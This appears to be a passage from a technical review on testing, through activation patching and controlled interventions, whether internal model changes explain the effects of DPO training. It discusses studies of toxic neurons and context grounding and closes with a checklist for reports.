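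Each model also had 49 control words, which were the targets of the other models. When Jiang and colleagues placed the words in ordinary sentences, the preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as the controls' values did. General effects of training, such as the optimiser or seeing more lists, should affect all 50 words alike, so they can't explain this difference. An accident of one run is also an unlikely explanation, because there were 50 targets.

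The effect is still modest, since another word had the highest value in almost two thirds of trials. It may also occur without a preference signal. Jiang and colleagues found that SFT on a set of mathematics or science questions raised the value of correct answers to new questions from the same set. Perhaps the axis responds partly to how likely a piece of text has become, and both kinds of training make their targets more likely. One could test this by running SFT on the preferred words until they are as likely as they are after DPO.

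When Jiang and colleagues told the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards higher value. Control words had little effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when told to use it. But raising the value of a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis may therefore help explain how confidently a model proceeds after using its preferred word, but there is no evidence that it explains why the model picks that word.

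## Testing an internal cause by intervention

Training can produce an internal change that doesn't cause the new behaviour, as the value-axis experiment suggests. To test whether a change is a cause, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the model's responses are affected.

A full case that some internal change explains an effect of DPO has four parts, usually in this order:

1. The trained model differs from the starting model in some internal respect.
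2. Undoing the difference in the trained model removes the gain in behaviour.
3. Creating the difference in the starting model produces the gain.
4. Other interventions of the same size don't have these effects, and the model otherwise still works normally.

### What each step can establish

An internal difference found after DPO training is only a candidate cause of the behaviour in question. Comparison runs can show that DPO produced the difference, but training changes thousands of internal quantities, and most of them may not influence that behaviour. Even a difference that is easy to detect may be in a part of the model where it has no effect on the behaviour. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which studies language models that use tools, reports that the layers where a linear classifier best separated errors were not necessarily those where an intervention could change the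 model's decisions.

The usual tool for removing or adding a difference is activation patching, which saves activations from one run of a model and inserts them into another. Most studies patch between two prompts in one model, but the method also works between a model before DPO and the same model after it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that breaking a behaviour by patching tests whether the activations are necessary for it, and restoring it tests whether they are sufficient, but neither result implies the other.

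Suppose DPO strengthens two attention heads, A and B. If either head is enough to produce the new behaviour, returning A to its original state changes nothing because B still produces the behaviour, but copying A into the starting model does produce it. If the behaviour needs both heads, returning A to its original state removes the behaviour, but copying A alone into the starting model does nothing. A study that runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss a real cause. Heimersheim and Nanda also cite a study in which other components restored about 70% of the effect lost when one was disabled, which made the disabled component look less than a third as important as it was.

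Removing a direction can also give a false positive. Suppose a starting model is polite in 50% of its responses and the DPO model in 80% (invented figures). If subtracting the direction brings the DPO model back to 50%, that fits the claim that DPO works through this direction. If the rate drops to 10%, politeness probably depended on the direction before training too, and the result is weak evidence about what DPO added. Subtracting the direction from the starting model as well would show whether politeness already depended on it.

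Adding a difference can produce the right behaviour through a mechanism that training did not use. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues got the expected change by patching what seemed to be the correct direction for a known feature, but that activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect.

Patching one layer can also transfer the effects of earlier layers. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied hidden states, one layer at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model and measured the log-probability gap on 80 preference pairs. The middle layers had the largest effect, and Chaudhury concluded that alignment is concentrated there. But the hidden state at layer 8 includes the earlier layers' output, so a peak at layer 8 doesn't mean that training mainly changed that layer. Layer 8 also has a negative coefficient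 in the regression that singles it out, so a larger difference between the two models there predicted a smaller effect. The comparison also covers all the post-training between the base and Instruct models, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO.

A large enough intervention in any direction changes a model's output, so experiments need to control for size, usually by comparing the intervention with one of the same length in a random direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of whether models can explain what influenced their answers, argues that each kind of evidence needs its own control. In its three main models, every apparently positive result failed the relevant control. A later experiment produced a result that passed, but the interventions it compared differed in size, which weakens the causal interpretation.

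Net improvement can hide an intervention's side effects. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* compares two interventions with net improvements of 40 and 39 decisions, but they differed by seven decisions that moved to another wrong action. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting a prompt can also lead to different conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push a model into abnormal states.

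Lin and Liu therefore want researchers who make causal claims about a network to state their assumptions, test at least one, and say what would follow if the assumptions failed. One assumption of activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They picked the papers by hand, so this doesn't measure how common the omission is.

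### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a linear probe that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. Then they looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. The closest ones promoted insults, swear words and sexual terms.

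Before any DPO training, Lee and colleagues subtracted these vectors from the last layer's hidden states while the model responded to 1,199 provocative prompts. To make the comparison with DPO fair, they chose subtraction strengths that raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) about as much as DPO did. Subtracting a single neuron's vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

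For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The chosen response was GPT-2's own continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the toxic neurons' output vectors. However, tiny changes across many neurons in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons less active. They concluded that DPO bypasses these neurons instead of removing them; the old capability also remained recoverable.

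The same probe guided the generation of the rejected training responses, so the loss rewarded moving away from whatever the probe detects. A shift away from the probe's direction is therefore expected, but the loss alone doesn't determine which neurons produce it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL regularisation explains why the changes are so small and widely spread. But training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, which could also have kept the weights close to their original values. A run with a different objective, stopped at the same toxicity score, would help separate these explanations.

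The experiments showed that the toxic neurons could affect toxicity and that DPO made them less active, but not how much of DPO's effect came from that drop in activity. Subtracting a whole vector at the last layer is a different and possibly much larger intervention than DPO's.

### The same claim in four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the fall in toxicity came from weaker activation of toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO on the same 24,576 pairs, using β = 0.1 and an extra KL penalty. In each model they found the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They then ran each model as it was before DPO, with only those neurons set to their average activations after DPO. If weaker activation of these neurons were the main cause, this patch should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity.

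| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

A stricter definition kept only neurons that promote recognisably toxic words. That left 3 to 59 neurons per model, which accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the effect.

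These results are good evidence that the toxic neurons are not the main cause, but the neurons still matter. In GPT-2 the 256 neurons are about 0.26% of all MLP neurons, so 23.9% of the effect is around 90 times their share of the neurons. The patch also tests only whether their change is sufficient to produce the effect. Returning the toxic neurons to their original activations in the DPO model might remove more or less than 23.9% of the effect, because the change in these neurons may interact with changes elsewhere.

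To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how each neuron's contribution along the probe's direction had changed. In every model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. The net effect was a small difference between two large, opposing sums. The researchers sorted the neurons that moved away into four groups by whether the output vector pointed with or against the probe and whether the original activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to between 0.138 and 0.278, reproducing 85% to 121% of DPO's effect.

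That result is weaker than it looks, because the four groups together contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity. Selecting neurons for this reason and then finding that they lower toxicity is nearly circular. The patch can even outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that moved toward toxicity. Yang and colleagues also report that, within the groups, toxic neurons become less active and anti-toxic ones more active, but this pattern follows from how they selected the neurons. Across all neurons, there was practically no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its shift in activation.

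Patching a neuron with an average also stops it from responding to the prompt. One could measure how much of the fall in toxicity comes from this by patching the same neurons with their pre-DPO averages. The patch also lowered F1, which here measures word overlap with real Wikipedia text, from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama, while DPO hardly changed it.

A better test used no activations from the DPO models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or lower in all four models, though F1 again dropped. Small changes spread across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. This makes the distributed explanation more plausible but doesn't prove that DPO's own shifts work the same way.

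The two studies agree more than the percentages suggest, since both found minimal changes in the weights and a shift spread over many neurons. Lee and colleagues thought the shift mattered because it reduced the toxic neurons' activation, but Yang and colleagues' patches are evidence that most of its effect doesn't pass through those neurons.

### Nine training runs from one checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, go through all four steps in their study of context grounding, which means following the prompt when it contradicts something the model has memorised. For example, if the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a grounded model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is.

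They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways: five variants of GRPO, three of SFT, and DPO with β = 0.5 on 4,500 pairs from ConFiQA, a dataset of such conflicts. They tested each model on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. They then measured how often the model followed the prompt, counting only answers that clearly matched either the prompt or the known fact.

| Training | Answers that followed the prompt |
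|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% |
| GRPO, five variants | 56.3% to 59.5% |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3% |
| SFT with conflicts, two variants | 60.2% and 62.0% |
| DPO | 64.6% |

On ConFiQA itself, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. But the results can't be used to rank the training objectives, because the data and training budget also varied. For example, four of the five GRPO runs had no conflicts in their training data. SFT on the chosen ConFiQA responses would be a natural comparison.

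Gupta and Gupta mainly ask whether the gains depend on something the model already had. Before training, they computed a grounding direction at layer 21 of 28 by taking the average hidden state on questions where the starting model followed the prompt and subtracting the average on questions where it followed its memory. Because this direction comes from the starting model, subtracting it wouldn't necessarily undo much of the training, whereas subtracting the shift in D-STEER's reversal test is bound to.

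They also disabled each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn, before and after DPO training, and listed the eight that mattered most for grounding each time. Seven heads were on both lists, whereas two sets of eight chosen at random would share about 0.2 heads on average. None of the top eight heads for recalling facts from memory were among the top eight for grounding. Disabling the grounding heads reversed the model's preference on 84% of the conflict questions but on less than 1% of the recall questions.

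So training kept the heads that grounding depends on, but the overlap can't explain why grounding improved, because the GRPO models that Gupta and Gupta examined also kept all eight heads and their grounding hardly changed. The grounding direction was stable too. During DPO, grounding on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first 160 of 800 steps, while the direction, re-estimated at each checkpoint, kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original. We would expect this if DPO makes more use of an existing mechanism, but the direction could also stay the same if DPO built something new elsewhere.

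One of their negative results shows why a single random control is not enough. Disabling a set of components in later layers that seemed to write the grounding signal reduced the signal by 0.174. But disabling each of 100 random sets of components reduced it by 0.141 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the 0.174 reduction was unremarkable. Disabling the eight attention heads reduced the signal by 0.638, more than disabling any of the random sets did.

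### Removing and adding the direction

For the interventions, Gupta and Gupta started with 500 ConFiQA questions and kept those that each model could answer from memory, leaving 131 to 137 per model for the three models below. The table gives the share of these questions that each model answered from the prompt.

| Intervention | Grounding direction | Random direction of equal length |
|---|---|---|
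| Subtract from the DPO model, strength 50 | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| Subtract from the SFT model trained with conflicts, strength 50 | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| Add to the starting model, strength 20 | 56.9% | 46.0% |

Without any intervention, the starting model followed the prompt on 46.7% of the questions and the DPO model on 75.9%, a gain of 29 percentage points. Subtracting the grounding direction from the DPO model lowered its rate by 28 points more than subtracting a random direction did. Subtracting the random direction lowered the rate by about 6 points, so a comparison with the unaltered DPO model would have overstated the grounding direction's effect.

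Part of the 28-point drop in answers from the prompt reflects a rise in answers that didn't clearly take one side. These made up 41% of answers with the grounding direction subtracted, compared with 27% for the random direction. Answers from memory therefore rose by only about 14 points. If the direction simply controlled which source the model uses, nearly all the lost answers should have switched to memory.

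Excluding unclear answers can also distort the measurement. When Gupta and Gupta counted only clear answers, one removal effect came out as 4 points instead of 16, because the intervention had changed which questions got clear answers. They recommend fixing the set of questions before intervening and dividing by the total number of questions in it.

In the SFT model, subtracting the direction lowered grounding to 26.7%, well below the starting model's 46.7%, so it must have removed some of the grounding that the model had before training. This is strong evidence that grounding depends on the direction. It is weaker evidence about the gain from training, because we would also need to know how the same subtraction affects the starting model.

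The layer and strength of an intervention also affect its result. In a DPO-trained Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting the direction cut grounding by 20 points at layer 15 but by only 2 at layer 21. Finding little effect from removing a direction at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the direction plays no role. Strengths that suit Qwen are 75% to 190% of the length of a typical Llama hidden state and severely damage Llama's output, so Gupta and Gupta rescaled them for each model family.

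Adding the direction to the starting model at a strength of 20 raised grounding from 46.7% to 56.9%. This 10.2-point gain is 35% of the 29.2 points gained with DPO. The model still answered from the prompt on every question where it had done so before, and its scores on two general benchmarks changed by about one standard error at most. A strength of 30 recovered 40% of DPO's gain, but the KL divergence at the altered position was 0.17, above Gupta and Gupta's limit of 0.1.

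The 35% is the 14 questions gained by the intervention divided by the 40 gained by DPO. A rough calculation suggests that, from sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

A random direction of equal length is also an imperfect match, because it disturbs the output less. At a strength of 20, the KL divergence was 0.076 for the grounding direction and 0.041 for the random one. The difference doesn't matter here, because stronger random directions, with a KL divergence of up to 0.095, still left grounding at about 45%.

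A carefully worded prompt raised the starting model's grounding to 55.5%, almost as much as adding the direction did. An intervention can therefore raise grounding without being the mechanism DPO uses, so the case that DPO uses the grounding direction depends on the results of both removing the direction and adding it.

### What the audit leaves open

Adding the direction left 65% of DPO's gain unexplained. DPO may use the same mechanism differently for different prompts, which a fixed vector can't reproduce, or it may have changed something that Gupta and Gupta didn't measure. They acknowledge that a stable direction and a stable set of heads don't rule out new computation elsewhere. They also found a second direction, nearly perpendicular to the first, that affected grounding largely independently of it.

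The starting model's log-probabilities for the competing answers predicted which answers DPO would change better than the hidden state's position along the grounding direction did. Given one question whose answer DPO changed and one whose answer it didn't, the log-probabilities identified the changed one 72% of the time, and the position did so 64% of the time. Adding the position to the log-probabilities hardly improved the prediction. This suggests that DPO mostly changed answers that were already close to changing, which can be predicted without knowing the network's internals.

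The scoring was also crude, because it only checked whether an answer contained certain words. Its results agreed only moderately with those of a language model judge, and agreement was worse for the altered models, which often mentioned an answer without committing to it. One author labelled 100 responses by hand, and these labels matched the judge's more often than they matched the word-based scores. DPO's gain on ConFiQA remains under the judge's labels, at 24 points.

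"Pre-existing" means present in the instruction-tuned model before this DPO run. Earlier post-training may have created the grounding direction, so the audit supports a claim about what this run reused, but not about what pre-training built.

### A checklist for reports and reviews

How comparable results are across studies depends on basic training details. β was 0.1 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, 0.5 in the grounding audit and 1 in D-STEER, so we expect the policies to have moved different distances for the same margin. Average margins can also hide quite different changes in individual pairs, as *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports for DPO applied to several preferences in sequence.

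| Item | What to report or look for |
|---|---|
| β | Its value, and any extra KL penalty |
| Reference model | The exact checkpoint, its earlier post-training, and whether it changed during the run |
| Log-probabilities | Changes for chosen and rejected responses separately, on training and held-out pairs |
| Margin | The average and the spread across a fixed set of held-out pairs |
| KL divergence | The trained policy's distance from the reference model, measured on its own responses, and the disturbance caused by each intervention |
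| Comparison runs | Runs that separate the preference signal from the data, the budget and the random seed |
| Intervention | The component or direction, the data used to find it, the layer, and the strength relative to a typical activation |
| Intervention controls | Many random alternatives of equal size, and the same removal in the starting model |
| Side effects | Unclear answers, text quality and general abilities |
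| Effect sizes | Scores for the starting, trained and altered models on the same questions, with the number of questions and the uncertainty |
| Wording of the claim | "Changed by DPO" for a difference, "needed for the gain" after a controlled removal, "enough for part of the gain" after a controlled addition |
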